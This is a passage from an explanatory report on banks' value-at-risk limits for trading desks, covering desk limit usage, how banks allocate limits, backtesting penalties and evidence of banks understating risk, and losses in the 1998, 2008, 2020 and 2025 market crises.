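Banks choose their own desks and describe them in their own words, so researchers search the descriptions for terms such as "Treasury" or "FX" and check the results by hand. Each bank also uses its own VaR model. In *Risk-averse Dealers in a Risk-free Market*, Li, Petrasek and Tian (2025) checked the reported VaRs of desks that trade Treasuries (US government bonds) by estimating each desk's VaR from market volatility and the desk's past profits and losses. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.55 with the reported figures.

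The reports cannot show a risk that the bank's VaR model misses. A trader who sold protection against a disaster that has a 0.1% chance of happening each day, as in the earlier example, would appear to be using 0% of the VaR limit.

### Most desks stay far below their limits

*Cross-Asset Limit Allocation of Trading Desks* (Bräuning, Du and Stein, 2026), presented at a conference in July 2026, is the broadest study. It covers 1,114 market-making desks at 16 banks from 2016 to 2023, which carried out more than 90% of US-based trading. The median desk used about 25% of its VaR limit. A tenth of desks typically used 2% or less, and only a tenth typically used more than 48%. But use varied over time, and in more than 5% of monthly observations a desk used over two-thirds of its limit.

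The credit-card measures that Eder and colleagues studied were much closer to their limits, with median usage of 73%. Card balances change slowly, whereas a desk's VaR can double in a few days.

Banks seldom changed the limits. A desk's VaR limit stayed the same in 84% of months, rose in 8% and fell in 8%. The 18 Treasury desks that Li and colleagues followed from January 2015 to March 2023 were similar. They used 30% of their limits on average, and a desk's limit changed on 0.5% of days, or slightly more than once a year.

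### How banks move limits between markets

When a desk's limit changed, the cause was often at the bank rather than in the desk's market. Bräuning and colleagues found that differences between banks in each month explained about a third of the variation in limit changes, while conditions common to an asset class, such as corporate bonds or currencies, explained very little.

The explained share rose from 36% to 45% when the analysis allowed for separate decisions by each bank about each asset class. Bräuning and colleagues take this as evidence that banks differ in how they divide limits among markets. However, this step sorts the desks into several thousand small groups, and a rough calculation from the sample sizes suggests that chance would add about seven of the nine percentage points. Chance would add only about four points to the bank-wide share, so the bank-wide finding is much firmer.

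Limits also tended to rise with a bank's capital. Bräuning and colleagues say that limits were about 20% higher when a bank's Tier 1 capital ratio (core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets) was one percentage point higher, although the coefficient they report implies about 35%. Either figure fits a hierarchy in which the bank's resources determine how much risk its desks may take.

The model explains how a bank might divide a fixed total. Desks earn the bid–ask spread, the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell. More trading uses more VaR, because customers' purchases and sales do not match exactly. A desk's costs rise as it approaches its limit, so it always leaves some of it unused. When the bank then sets the next period's limits, it has to cut one market's limit to raise another's.

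Suppose another $1 million of VaR limit would earn $80,000 a month in municipal bonds, which US states and cities issue, and $50,000 in corporate bonds. The bank would gain $30,000 a month by moving $1 million of limit from the corporate desk to the municipal desk. As the municipal desk grows, it has to accept smaller spreads to attract more business, so the advantage shrinks. The bank stops moving limits when the gain no longer covers the cost of moving them.

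The model holds the sum of the limits constant, which is simpler than holding the firm's VaR constant. Moving $1 million of limit from the corporate desk to the municipal desk could still increase the firm's VaR if the municipal desk's results are more closely correlated with the rest of the bank's than the corporate desk's are.

To test the model, Bräuning and colleagues looked at what happened when rival banks closed desks. If Bank A leaves the municipal bond market, Bank B's municipal desk has less competition and should become more profitable. Bank B might then raise that desk's limit and cut limits elsewhere. The table gives their estimates for a one-standard-deviation increase in closures at other banks, measured by the closed desks' VaR limits.

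| Measure | Same asset class | The bank's other asset classes, next month |
|---|---|---|
| VaR limit | 15% higher the next month | 14% lower |
| Positions | 15% larger | 10% smaller |
| Turnover | About 5% higher, but not statistically significant | 13% lower |
| VaR | No significant change | 13% lower |

These results fit the model, but the test has a weakness. The regressions compare banks within the same asset class and month. Banks that kept their desks open that month all faced the same closures elsewhere. Only banks that closed desks had a different figure, so the estimates depend on comparing the two groups. The same pattern could appear if Bank A gave its municipal desk's old limit to its own corporate bond desk. Bank A would still be moving limits between markets, but its exit need not have affected Bank B.

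The size of the cuts is also hard to reconcile with a fixed total. If a bank divided its limits equally among seven asset classes, it could offset a 15% increase in one by cutting the other six by 2.5% each. Differences in the size of the asset classes might explain part of the gap between 2.5% and the actual cuts.

VaR in the other asset classes fell almost as much as the limits did, which is also surprising. A desk using 25% of its limit would be using only 29% after a 14% cut, so the cut would not force it to sell anything. Desks may aim to use a steady share of their limits, treating a lower limit as a sign that the bank wants them to do less business. Or managers may have decided to shrink the business first and then lowered the limit to match.

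### What desks do as they approach a limit

The average Treasury desk in Li and colleagues' study held long and short positions in securities that added up to $26.7 billion, but its VaR was only $4.2 million, compared with a limit of $12.2 million. Long and short positions in similar bonds largely offset each other in the VaR calculation.

Li and colleagues tested whether a desk that was using more of its limit than usual reduced its positions afterwards. They allowed for permanent differences between desks and for anything that affected all the desks on the same day. Their estimates imply that a desk whose limit use rises from 30% to 82% will have a net position about 6% smaller a week later than it would have had otherwise. With derivatives included, the reduction is about 9%. Gross positions shrink by only about 2%, which makes sense because VaR gives credit for offsetting positions. (Li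 and colleagues describe these as the effects of doubling limit use, but on their logarithmic scale the estimates correspond to a 2.7-fold increase.)

Most of the reduction came when a desk's limit use was in the top quarter of its range over the past year. Desks first adjusted positions they had held for less than 30 days. They also earned more on new trades relative to their VaR, probably by charging customers more or turning down less profitable business.

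A desk with an unusually large position would probably reduce it eventually even without a limit. The researchers therefore looked for changes in limit use that did not come from the Treasury desk's own decisions. They used changes in limits at the bank's other desks, assuming that these reflect the whole bank's willingness to take risk and are unrelated to Treasuries. This method raised the estimated reduction in net positions after a week to about a quarter.

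The assumption is doubtful if banks move limits between markets as Bräuning and colleagues describe. A bank that expects poor profits in Treasuries might therefore give its currency desk a larger limit. Comparing Treasury desks at the same bank on the same day avoids some of these problems, because it removes the effects of anything shared by the whole bank. This comparison gave a reduction of about 6% after a week, similar to the original estimate.

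Two studies from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston use another method. In *Dealer Risk Limits and Currency Returns*, Barbiero, Bräuning and colleagues (2024) collected 1,071 limit changes at 167 currency desks belonging to 11 banks. They predicted each day's change from the desk's recent limits and limit use, and from what was happening at the bank's other currency desks, then treated the unexplained part as a shock unrelated to the currency market. Such a shock might occur when a bank tightens a desk's limits after a regulator criticises its controls. A few banks handle most currency trading, so a shock at one of them can affect the whole market.

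Barbiero and colleagues found that when limits tightened by one standard deviation, bid–ask spreads widened by about 6%. If investors were also selling a currency heavily, it fell by 0.33% on top of the roughly 1% fall from the selling. The effect on exchange rates disappeared after a quarter, perhaps because other dealers took over the business.

The effects in Treasuries were smaller. *The Effect of Primary Dealer Constraints on Intermediation in the Treasury Market* (Bräuning and Stein, 2024) covers 14 banks that own primary dealers, the firms that trade directly with the Federal Reserve and bid at government bond auctions. Tightening limits by one standard deviation reduced the banks' net positions by 2.1% and turnover by 1.7%, and widened spreads by 2.4%. Dealers also bid for about 5% less at auctions. The limits had no significant effect on positions in Treasury bills, which use very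 little VaR because their prices hardly move.

Neither study found a significant effect on its main market outcomes when it used raw limit changes instead of estimated shocks. That may be because banks raise limits when markets are busy, which would hide the harm from tighter limits. But the lack of a significant effect also means the results depend heavily on whether the shocks were estimated correctly.

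### March 2020

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, investment funds and foreign central banks rushed to sell Treasuries for cash. Market-making desks would normally have bought many of these bonds and resold them later. But volatility had jumped, which raised the desks' VaR even if they made no trades. On March 13, 2020, the Treasury desks in Li and colleagues' study were using between 15% and 108% of their limits. Average usage approached 100% later in the month.

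Banks raised some limits, but VaR rose faster. The chance that a Treasury desk's limit would rise on a given day in March was 3%, ten times the usual rate, or about two increases for every three desks over the month. Anderson, McArthur and Wang (2022), in *Internal Risk Limits of Dealers and Corporate Bond Market Making*, found that banks also eased limits on corporate bond desks by less than the desks' risk increased. They also found that desks closer to their limits added less to their inventories afterwards, especially during the crisis.

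On March 16 the Federal Reserve began buying $40 billion to $75 billion of Treasuries a day. It does not disclose which dealer sold it which bonds, so Li and colleagues matched its purchases to dealers' transaction records by bond, size, price and time. Desks with above-median VaR use on March 13 reduced their net positions more than the others. For a rise in limit use of the same proportion as before, from 30% to 82%, the estimates for March to June imply that a dealer:

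- was about 17 percentage points more likely to sell to the Federal Reserve the next day
- accepted a price about 0.8 cents lower per $100 of bonds, or 2.1 cents lower for bonds with more than ten years left
- bought about 15% less from clients.

The difference between short and long bonds helps identify the cause. Long bonds have more volatile prices and use more VaR, so a desk near its VaR limit gains more room by selling them than by selling the same amount of short bonds. If the desk were worried only about the total size of its holdings, selling $100 million of either would help equally. However, the price differences were small. A difference of 0.8 cents per $100 comes to $800 on a $10 million sale.

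After the Federal Reserve bought bonds from dealers, the dealers could buy more from clients, including bonds not on its purchase list. Li and colleagues conclude that in a crisis, removing risk from dealers helps more than relaxing regulations such as the leverage ratio, which limits a bank's total assets relative to its capital. They found little sign that the leverage ratio affected positions from day to day.

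Bräuning and Stein give regulation more weight. On April 1, 2020, the Federal Reserve temporarily excluded Treasuries from the leverage ratio. Banks with lower ratios then increased their Treasury holdings more, by about 9–10% for each percentage point of difference. The two studies largely measure different things. A VaR limit restricts the net risk of a desk's positions, while the leverage ratio restricts their gross size, so a bank can have room under one and not the other.

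The limits stopped desks from buying bonds in a market that nobody understood well, which is what a risk manager would want. But they also made the market worse for everyone who needed to sell. Most of that harm falls on others, so the bank has little reason to consider it when setting a limit.

Some of the withdrawal would probably have happened without VaR limits. Li and colleagues note that dealers also could not absorb a wave of Treasury sales in September 1939, and the Federal Reserve had to step in. They use this episode to argue that modern regulation cannot be the whole explanation. The same reasoning applies to VaR limits, which banks did not have in 1939.

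Banks could reduce the problem by relying less on VaR in volatile markets. The same bonds use about as much of a limit on interest-rate sensitivity in a crisis as on a quiet day. Eleven of the 18 Treasury desks had both this kind of limit and a VaR limit, and their net positions responded to both, though more strongly to VaR. But the bonds are riskier when prices swing more, and a bank that ignored this could lose more.

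Market-making was still profitable at the start of the pandemic. In *Impact of the Volcker Rule on the Trading Revenue...*, Modig, Inanoglu and Lynch (2025) studied 21 large trading firms over 100 days around that time and found trading profits consistent with fees, commissions and wider spreads on heavy trading. The researchers credit the Volcker Rule with making trading revenue more stable, but all 21 firms went through the same crisis, so it is hard to know how they would have done without the rule.

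### Why desks keep so much room

The events of March 2020 suggest one reason desks leave so much of their limits unused. A desk using 30% of its limit can hold the same positions while volatility triples, but one using 80% would breach its limit if volatility rose by more than a quarter. If a breach means selling in a falling market or asking several managers for approval, desks have a reason to stay well below their limits. Compliance staff at large banks also told Li and colleagues informally that banks impose substantial fines for breaches.

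A market-maker also has to be ready for large orders. A pension fund may want to sell $500 million of bonds in the morning, and the desk may need until evening to find buyers. The reports show limit use only at the end of the day, so a desk that was using 70% of its limit at noon and 25% at the close would appear to have used only 25%.

A desk may reach another limit before its VaR limit. For example, a desk using 25% of its VaR limit could be using 95% of its limit on a single company's bonds. Bräuning and Stein warn that VaR use alone does not necessarily show how constrained a bank is, because a bank may prefer to stay well below its limit.

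Desk heads also have reasons to ask for more than they need. A larger limit has little downside for them if the bank does not charge for the unused part, and it makes them less likely to need an increase at a bad moment. Managers may agree because the bank must keep records of breaches for its regulator. If these incentives are the main reason for the unused room, many limits are too loose to control much on ordinary days.

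These figures are low because the desks use only part of their limits. In Dresel and colleagues' simulation, every trader used their whole limit, and the division's total was only 31% because their bets offset one another. If each desk in the earlier four-desk example used 25% of its $39.5 million limit, the firm's VaR would be $25 million, a quarter of what the board had allowed.

These data don't show whether a desk is far below its limit because its traders are cautious or because the limit is too high. The Treasury desk that was using 15% of its limit on March 13, 2020 may have held very few bonds out of caution, or its limit may have been so large that even a crisis could not bring the desk near it. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how much the bank could afford to lose on that desk and how much the desk could have lost if it had used the whole limit.

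## Statistical tests of whether banks understate their risk

A desk can also appear far below its limit because the bank's model understates its risk. If the model shows 80% of the true VaR, a desk with a $10 million limit can take $12.5 million of risk without a breach. The bank may also hold less capital if it uses the same model to calculate its capital requirement.

Backtesting can help check whether a bank understates its risk. If the bank's model is correct, taking more risk should raise its reported VaR but not the number of exceptions. If exceptions become more common when the bank is short of capital, it may be understating its risk to save capital.

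### The penalty for too many exceptions

Regulators have penalised banks for frequent exceptions since the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of 'backtesting'* (1996). Under the original rules, a bank's capital requirement was normally its average 10-day VaR over the past 60 days, times a multiplier of at least 3 that rose with the number of exceptions in the past 250 trading days. The current standard uses expected shortfall and a smaller multiplier, but exceptions raise the multiplier by almost the same percentages.

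| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Original multiplier | Current multiplier | Increase in requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | None |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 17% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | 25% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | 28% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 33% |

Under the original rules, the fifth exception raises the multiplier by 0.40, and the bank then has to prove that its model is sound. Each exception from the sixth to the tenth adds only 0.10 or 0.15. The eleventh adds nothing, although the supervisor may have withdrawn permission to use the model by then. A bank with four exceptions therefore has a much stronger reason to report a high VaR than a bank with six.

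The Basel Committee's *Application guidance* explains that the increases should roughly make up for the model's error. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers 98% of days. With normally distributed results, a 99% VaR is about 1.14 times as large as a 98% VaR, and 3 × 1.14 is about 3.4.

This makes the penalty mild. A bank that understates its VaR by 20% would have about eight exceptions a year, again assuming normal results, and a multiplier of 3.75. Its requirement would be 0.8 × 3.75, or 3 times its true VaR, the same as for a bank that reports its VaR accurately. Until the exceptions accumulated, it would have held a fifth less capital, and the higher multiplier does not offset that earlier saving.

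Even a correct model has five or more exceptions in about one year in nine, so supervisors can waive the yellow-zone increase if a bank shows that it was unlucky. A bank with a poor model can also stay in the green zone by luck. The chance of this is 13% if the model covers only 97% of days.

### Banks with less equity had more exceptions

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, tested whether banks respond to these incentives. They collected VaRs and exceptions from the financial reports of 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe, giving 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013. They compared each bank's equity (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) at the start of a quarter with its exceptions during that quarter.

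When a bank's equity ratio was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the quarter, a large increase given that the average was 0.54 a quarter. One standard deviation is also a large change, equivalent to a fall in equity from 5.6% of assets to 3.4%. The estimate controls for permanent differences between banks and for anything that affected all of them in the same quarter.

Begley and colleagues calculate that the extra exceptions correspond to understating VaR by about 20% if results are normally distributed. In 2008 the capital requirement for trading averaged 4.1% of the banks' core capital, so a 20% cut would have saved an average bank about 0.8% of its core capital. The bank with the highest requirement, 13.3%, would have saved more than three times as much. The link between equity and exceptions was strongest at banks with large trading businesses, which had the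 most to gain. It was also almost twice as strong after a bank's share price fell by at least 5% in a quarter, when raising new equity would have been harder.

Begley and colleagues based a second test on the jump in the penalty at five exceptions. They counted each bank's exceptions over three quarters, then looked at the next quarter. A bank with three or fewer would probably finish the year in the green zone, so it had a reason to be cautious. They assumed that a bank with four to eight expected to be in the yellow zone anyway. Banks with three or fewer averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 2.38 for banks with four to eight. The gap remained among banks near the line, which averaged 0.50 after two or three exceptions and 2.48 after four to seven.

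Low equity also had a stronger effect in the yellow group. When the researchers moved the dividing line from four exceptions to three, five or six, this difference was no longer statistically significant. They take this as evidence that the penalty caused the difference.

But the test has only 24 observations in the yellow group, and exceptions tend to cluster even at honest banks. The position of the line is also questionable. A bank with exactly four exceptions is still in the green zone, and if its model is correct, it has a 53% chance of avoiding a fifth over the next quarter. That bank arguably has the most to gain from caution, yet the test groups it with banks that have little to lose. Moving the line to five exceptions fixes this, but the result then disappears.

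### Could slow models explain it?

Models can lag when volatility rises, which would cause exceptions without any intent to understate risk. With three years of data, historical simulation puts a 99% VaR at about the eighth-worst day, so a bank can have several exceptions before its estimate catches up. This lag could explain the link with equity only if volatility rose more at some banks than at others. Suppose one bank owns mortgage bonds and another owns government bonds. If mortgage bonds fall and then become even more volatile, the first bank will have less equity and more exceptions, even if its staff are honest.

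Begley and colleagues tried several ways to rule this out:

- They left out 2007, to give banks time to update their models after volatility first rose. The result barely changed.
- They allowed for each bank's exceptions in the previous quarter, which should reveal an outdated model. The effect of equity fell by about a quarter but remained significant.
- They allowed for the mix of risks in each bank's trading and for how closely its share price followed stock and mortgage-bond markets. Neither made much difference.
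- They compared how reported VaRs responded to past stock market volatility. The VaRs of low-equity banks responded less, which suggests that these banks used their discretion to choose lower volatility figures, although the evidence was statistically weak.

These checks make slow models a less convincing explanation but do not rule them out. Begley and colleagues argue that banks update their models frequently, yet Bank of America refreshed its historical data only once a quarter until early 2008. The effect also comes mainly from the financial crisis. When the researchers left out mid-2007 to the end of 2009, still allowing for differences between banks and quarters, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. Banks may have understated risk when capital was scarce, or the models of the worst-hit banks may have failed because the markets they traded in changed the most.

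### Softer models

A bank's choice of method is visible before any loss occurs. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, records the methods that 17 large banks disclosed from 2002 to 2019. The table compares banks that made each choice with those that did not.

| Choice | Reported VaR | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation, which generates random market scenarios | 10% higher | 57% fewer |
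| Multiplying a one-day VaR by √10 instead of calculating a 10-day VaR directly | 13% higher | 70% fewer |
| Using more than the required one year of data | 50% higher | 38% more |

The last row looks contradictory. A longer history usually includes more volatile periods, which raises VaR, but at the start of a crisis it also contains more calm days from before it. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the difference in exceptions was smaller and no longer significant.

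None of these choices had much effect on a bank's chance of a capital penalty. Banks could therefore use a less conservative method and report less risk, usually without being penalized later. Banks with low equity were about 30% less likely to make the conservative choices, although the draft is inconsistent about which holding period these banks preferred.

Banks seldom changed their simulation method, so much of this evidence comes from comparing different banks. A bank with little equity might avoid Monte Carlo simulation because it is harder to run, or report a lower VaR because its positions are safer. In the published version, *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026) address the second possibility, finding that banks with a softer simulation method had more actual market risk while reporting less to the regulator.

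Banks also revise their models. Sizova (2021), in *Banks’ Next Top Model*, found 98 revisions at 19 banks from 2002 to 2016. Of these, 53 implied lower capital requirements, 30 implied higher ones, and the rest had no clear effect. Each additional exception in the past year raised the chance of a revision by about six percentage points and the chance of a switch to a stricter model by about three.

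Banks had almost three times as many exceptions in quarters when they revised their models, even if the new model was stricter. Sizova concludes that the penalties do little to improve models. But she counted the exceptions and the revision in the same quarter, so the exceptions may have come first and prompted the revision. Exceptions were also 2.33 times as common in the quarter after a bank switched to a looser model, which is more persuasive because the switch clearly came first.

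Sizova also warns that the current Basel standard halves the penalties, for example from 0.40 to 0.20 for five exceptions. But the Basel Committee also halved the basic multiplier, from 3 to 1.5, so the penalty remains the same share of the requirement.

### Cautious VaRs and hidden exceptions

In calm years, banks seem to have overstated their VaRs. A correct 99% model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, but the banks that Begley and colleagues studied averaged only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. If results were normally distributed, the 0.09 average would mean that VaRs were about 28% too high. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002), whom Begley and colleagues cite, also found conservative VaRs at six large US banks between 1998 and 2000. Exceptions averaged about 0.2 a quarter from 2011 to 2019 in the longer sample that Mariathasan and colleagues used.

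Some of this caution may be an illusion. VaR estimates what the previous evening's positions could lose, but many banks compared it with daily profits that also included fees and the results of trades made during the day. Suppose a bank's true VaR is $100 million but it reports $80 million. It should have about eight exceptions a year. If its daily profits also include $20 million of steady fees, only a trading loss of more than $100 million counts as an exception, and the expected number falls to 2.5, the same as if the bank had reported its true VaR and left out the fees.

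Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010), in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, examined the annual reports of the world's 200 largest commercial banks from 2005 to 2008. Fewer than 6% of the banks tested their models on results that excluded both fees and trading during the day. Those banks averaged 6.12 exceptions, compared with 3.18 for the whole sample. The researchers estimate that 23.5% of models fail the Basel test when both are excluded, but only 10.8% when both are included. By their rough calculation, including them could reduce an average bank's capital for market risk by 17%.

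Banks that used clean results tended to be larger and were more often European, so other differences could explain part of the gap. The gap remained after Frésard and colleagues controlled for bank characteristics and market conditions. The Spanish bank La Caixa published both kinds of result, which allows a comparison within one bank. In 2007 it had eight exceptions with clean results and three with full results. In 2008 it had five with clean results and nine with full results, probably because trading during the day had become volatile enough to cause more exceptions than the fees concealed.

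The Basel Committee had warned that fee income could mask problems with a model, and its current standard excludes fees and commissions from backtesting.

A bank can overstate its VaR in one year and understate it in another. When capital is plentiful, a high VaR costs the bank little and helps keep it in the green zone. When losses have reduced its equity, new capital is expensive and a low VaR becomes more valuable. A model that adjusts slowly can produce the same pattern by accident, with estimates that are too high after a turbulent period and too low when turbulence returns. Averaging across years hides both errors. Begley and colleagues' study found 0.54 exceptions a quarter overall, close to the expected 0.63, but that average combines very low numbers in calm years with 1.52 a quarter from 2007 to 2009.

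### From the bank's capital to a desk's limit

These studies test whether banks understate their total risk to save capital, not whether a desk near its limit understates its own risk. The incentives differ. A bank short of capital might choose a model that reports less risk for every desk, even those far below their limits. The head of a desk near its limit wants a lower VaR only for that desk, but risk staff normally control the model. JPMorgan's 2012 losses involved a new VaR model and mismarked positions, but a single case cannot show how often desks understate their risk.

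A bank-wide count of exceptions can also hide a problem on one desk. If one desk in the earlier four-desk example reports half its true VaR, the firm's reported VaR falls only from $100 million to $89 million, because the other three report correctly. The firm would then expect about five exceptions a year instead of 2.5, and would still finish in the green zone in almost half of all years.

Li and colleagues found that Treasury desks' reported VaRs were correlated with the VaRs they estimated for those desks. This correlation also cannot show whether the desks steadily understated their risk, because it would be the same if every desk had reported half as much.

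A direct test would need each desk's daily VaR, limit and profit, all of which large US banks report under the Volcker Rule. Researchers could study desks whose limits the bank had cut for reasons unrelated to their business. If a desk's reported VaR then fell and its exceptions became more common, it would probably have complied with the lower limit partly by understating its risk. Comparing desks near their limits with other desks would be misleading, because a desk that understates its VaR also appears to use less of its limit.

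## Loss records from crises, when separate desks lost money together

A firm can exceed its VaR limit when correlations rise, even if every desk measures its own VaR accurately. In the four-desk example, with every desk at its $39.5 million limit, a rise in correlation from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the firm's VaR from $100 million to √13.6 × $39.5 million, or about $146 million. Each desk's own VaR stays the same, so checking the desks one by one would not reveal a breach.

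Higher volatility is easier to notice because it raises each desk's VaR as well.

| Change | Each desk's VaR, starting at its limit | Firm VaR | Firm VaR if desks start at a quarter of their limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $39.5m | $100m | $25m |
| Correlation rises to 0.8 | $39.5m | $146m | $36m |
| Volatility doubles | $79m | $200m | $50m |
| Both | $79m | $292m | $73m |

The median US market-making desk uses about a quarter of its limit, so the last column is closer to normal practice. The unused part of the desks' limits would keep this firm within $100 million even if both changes happened at once.

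A single cause often raises volatility and correlation together. Suppose a fifth of the variance (the squared standard deviation) of each desk's results comes from something all four share, such as investors' general willingness to take risk. The correlation between any two desks is then 0.2. If the shared part becomes four times as volatile and nothing else changes, each desk's volatility doubles and the correlation rises to 0.8, as in the last row. A crisis loss may therefore not divide cleanly into a part caused by volatility and a part caused by correlation.

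### Extreme losses that coincide

Two desks can have a low correlation and still suffer their worst losses on the same days. Suppose their results are unrelated and normally distributed on 199 days out of 200, but on the remaining day both lose three times their usual standard deviation. Their correlation over all 200 days is about 0.04, but when one desk loses more than its 99% VaR, the other does too about half the time. Under a normal model with the same correlation, that chance would be 1.3%.

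Statisticians call this tendency tail dependence. They measure it by taking the chance that one desk has an extreme loss given that the other has one, and finding the value this chance approaches as the losses considered become rarer. If the desks' results follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.2, the chance is 3.4% for losses that each desk expects once in 100 days and 0.14% for losses it expects once in 10,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. Under a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which makes extreme results more common, it approaches about 13% at the same correlation. Raising the correlation in a normal model makes joint losses more likely, but the chance still eventually falls towards zero for any correlation below 1.

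Borrowing is one reason that losses in separate markets coincide. Suppose a fund owns $100 billion of bonds, bought with $95 billion of borrowed money and $5 billion of its own. A 1% fall in prices reduces its own money to $4 billion. If its lenders don't let its assets exceed 20 times its own money, it has to sell $19 billion of bonds. Those sales lower the price, so a bank desk that owns the same bonds loses money even if it has never dealt with the fund. The price falls further when more investors hold the same position.

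The selling can also spread to unrelated markets. A lender that has lost money on one borrower may demand more collateral from all its borrowers, who then sell whatever they can to raise it. Some hedges then fail too. A trader who owns corporate bonds might short Treasuries to cancel out the interest-rate risk. If frightened investors sell corporate bonds and buy Treasuries, the trader loses on both positions.

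### 1998

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) began 1998 with about $4.8 billion of equity, according to Edwards's *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*. Russia devalued the ruble and defaulted on debt that August, and LTCM nearly failed. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York coordinated a rescue. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* explains that such a failure could spread because highly leveraged firms trade heavily with one another.

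Accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999) treats excessive borrowing as the main policy issue, whereas Feridun's *Value at Risk* mainly blames the fund's VaR system. *Risk Management Lessons from Long-Term Capital Management* attributes the underestimated risk to a short price history and concentrated positions. It also criticises the fund for using the same estimated correlations to choose positions and to measure their risk. This is dangerous because the positions that look best are often the ones whose risk the estimates understate most. These explanations are compatible, since a VaR that is too low makes heavy borrowing look safe.

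*Hedge Funds and Financial Stability* (Alquist and Lewis, 2025) calls LTCM an isolated case. Alquist works for the hedge funds' trade association. Even if the paper is right about hedge funds, banks have had similar clusters of losses several times since LTCM.

In 1998 those losses built up over weeks more than on any single day. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, studied six large US banks from January 1998 to March 2000. Only one had more than three exceptions, but almost all of the exceptions fell between August and October 1998. At two banks, the average exception exceeded the VaR by more than two standard deviations of daily profit. If daily profits were normally distributed, a loss that large would occur about once in 500 years.

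The correlations between the banks' daily profits were mostly below 0.2, and they stayed low during those three months. Correlations between five-day profits were roughly twice as high. Berkowitz and O'Brien suggest that shocks reached different markets on different days and that banks had some choice about when to report losses on rarely traded positions. If desks behaved like these banks, a one-day VaR would understate the risk of a bad week. In the four-desk example, a five-day correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.2 would raise the firm's five-day VaR from $224 million to $262 million.

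### 2007 and 2008

Exceptions were much more common in the next crisis. FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* reports that UBS had 16 in the third quarter of 2007 and Credit Suisse had seven, when a correct 99% model would produce fewer than one on average. Bear Stearns had ten at 95% confidence, about three times the expected number.

UBS's 16 exceptions were its first since 1998. A correct model would have produced about 22 over those nine years, so the bank's long-run average looked fine. But all 16 losses came within three months, and a good long-run average doesn't help a bank absorb them.

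*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found the same pattern in confidential daily data from five large US banks. Before June 2007, losses almost never exceeded VaR. During the crisis, they exceeded it on 2.7–4% of days at three banks, 5% at a fourth and 10% at the fifth, which would mean 25 exceptions in a year. Over the whole period, only one bank's exception rate differed significantly from 1%.

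The banks' VaRs took months to catch up. O'Brien and Szerszen compared them with a GARCH model, which forecasts volatility from recent results and reacts much faster. Its exceptions were also too frequent, but they were fewer than the banks' and did not cluster. This suggests that slow estimates caused much of the problem. The comparison does not show that correlations stayed the same, because they fitted the model to each bank's total profit. If desks began losing money together, that total would become more volatile, and the model would react to that too.

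The slow adjustment also counts against some economists' explanation of the crisis, that VaR limits make many banks sell at once when volatility rises. The five banks' VaRs rose together, but O'Brien and Szerszen doubt that such gradual increases could have had a strong effect on markets. Berkowitz and O'Brien found no common pattern in their six banks' VaRs in 1998. The evidence that limits added to the selling is better for March 2020, when Treasury desks near their limits reduced their positions.

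### March 2020

The records for March 2020 divide losses by business. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) uses data from nine of the most important US banks, which had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, about ten times the expected number.

| Business | Exceptions to which it contributed | Losses on those days |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 50 | $2.3bn |
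| Interest rates | 32 | $1.7bn |
| Shares | 20 | $0.9bn |
| Currencies, commodities and securitisations | 25 | $1.3bn |

On average, more than two of these four groups contributed to each exception. This is direct evidence of joint losses, but it exaggerates how often they happen. A bank is more likely to have an exception when several businesses lose money, so a sample of exceptions would contain many such days even if the businesses were unrelated. Losses on interest rates also came earlier in the crash than losses on shares.

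Volatility clearly rose. The S&P 500 fell 12% on its worst day, twice its one-in-a-hundred daily loss during 2007–2009, though comparing a worst day with a one-in-a-hundred day exaggerates the difference. Abboud and colleagues also tested VaR models on a portfolio split equally between shares, Treasuries and corporate bonds. The best model, a GARCH model updated daily, had six exceptions in the quarter for this portfolio, compared with five for shares alone, four for corporate bonds and one for Treasuries. Mixing the assets did not make exceptions rarer, which may reflect a failure of diversification, but a difference of one or two exceptions is weak evidence.

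The nine banks averaged 6.3 exceptions each, close to the best model's six, and Abboud and colleagues conclude that the exceptions came mainly from unusual markets rather than bad models. Regulators agreed and disregarded the exceptions between March 6 and March 27. An earlier temporary measure had already spared banks a $3.3 billion increase in capital requirements. Unusual markets are a reasonable argument against penalising the banks, but the board still needs to know how much the bank could lose. If even a good model fails in such markets, the board needs a limit that does not depend on the model.

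The losses in the table exclude fees and intraday trading profits, which together exceeded the losses. In 2008 trading had dried up, and banks had much less new income to offset their losses.

### The 2025 tariffs

US banks' exceptions reached their highest level since 2021 in the second quarter of 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on April 2. According to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*, Goldman Sachs lost $295 million over two exception days, JPMorgan $188 million over two and Morgan Stanley $87 million on one. The losses were small next to the banks' income; JPMorgan's trading revenue, for example, averaged $139 million a day.

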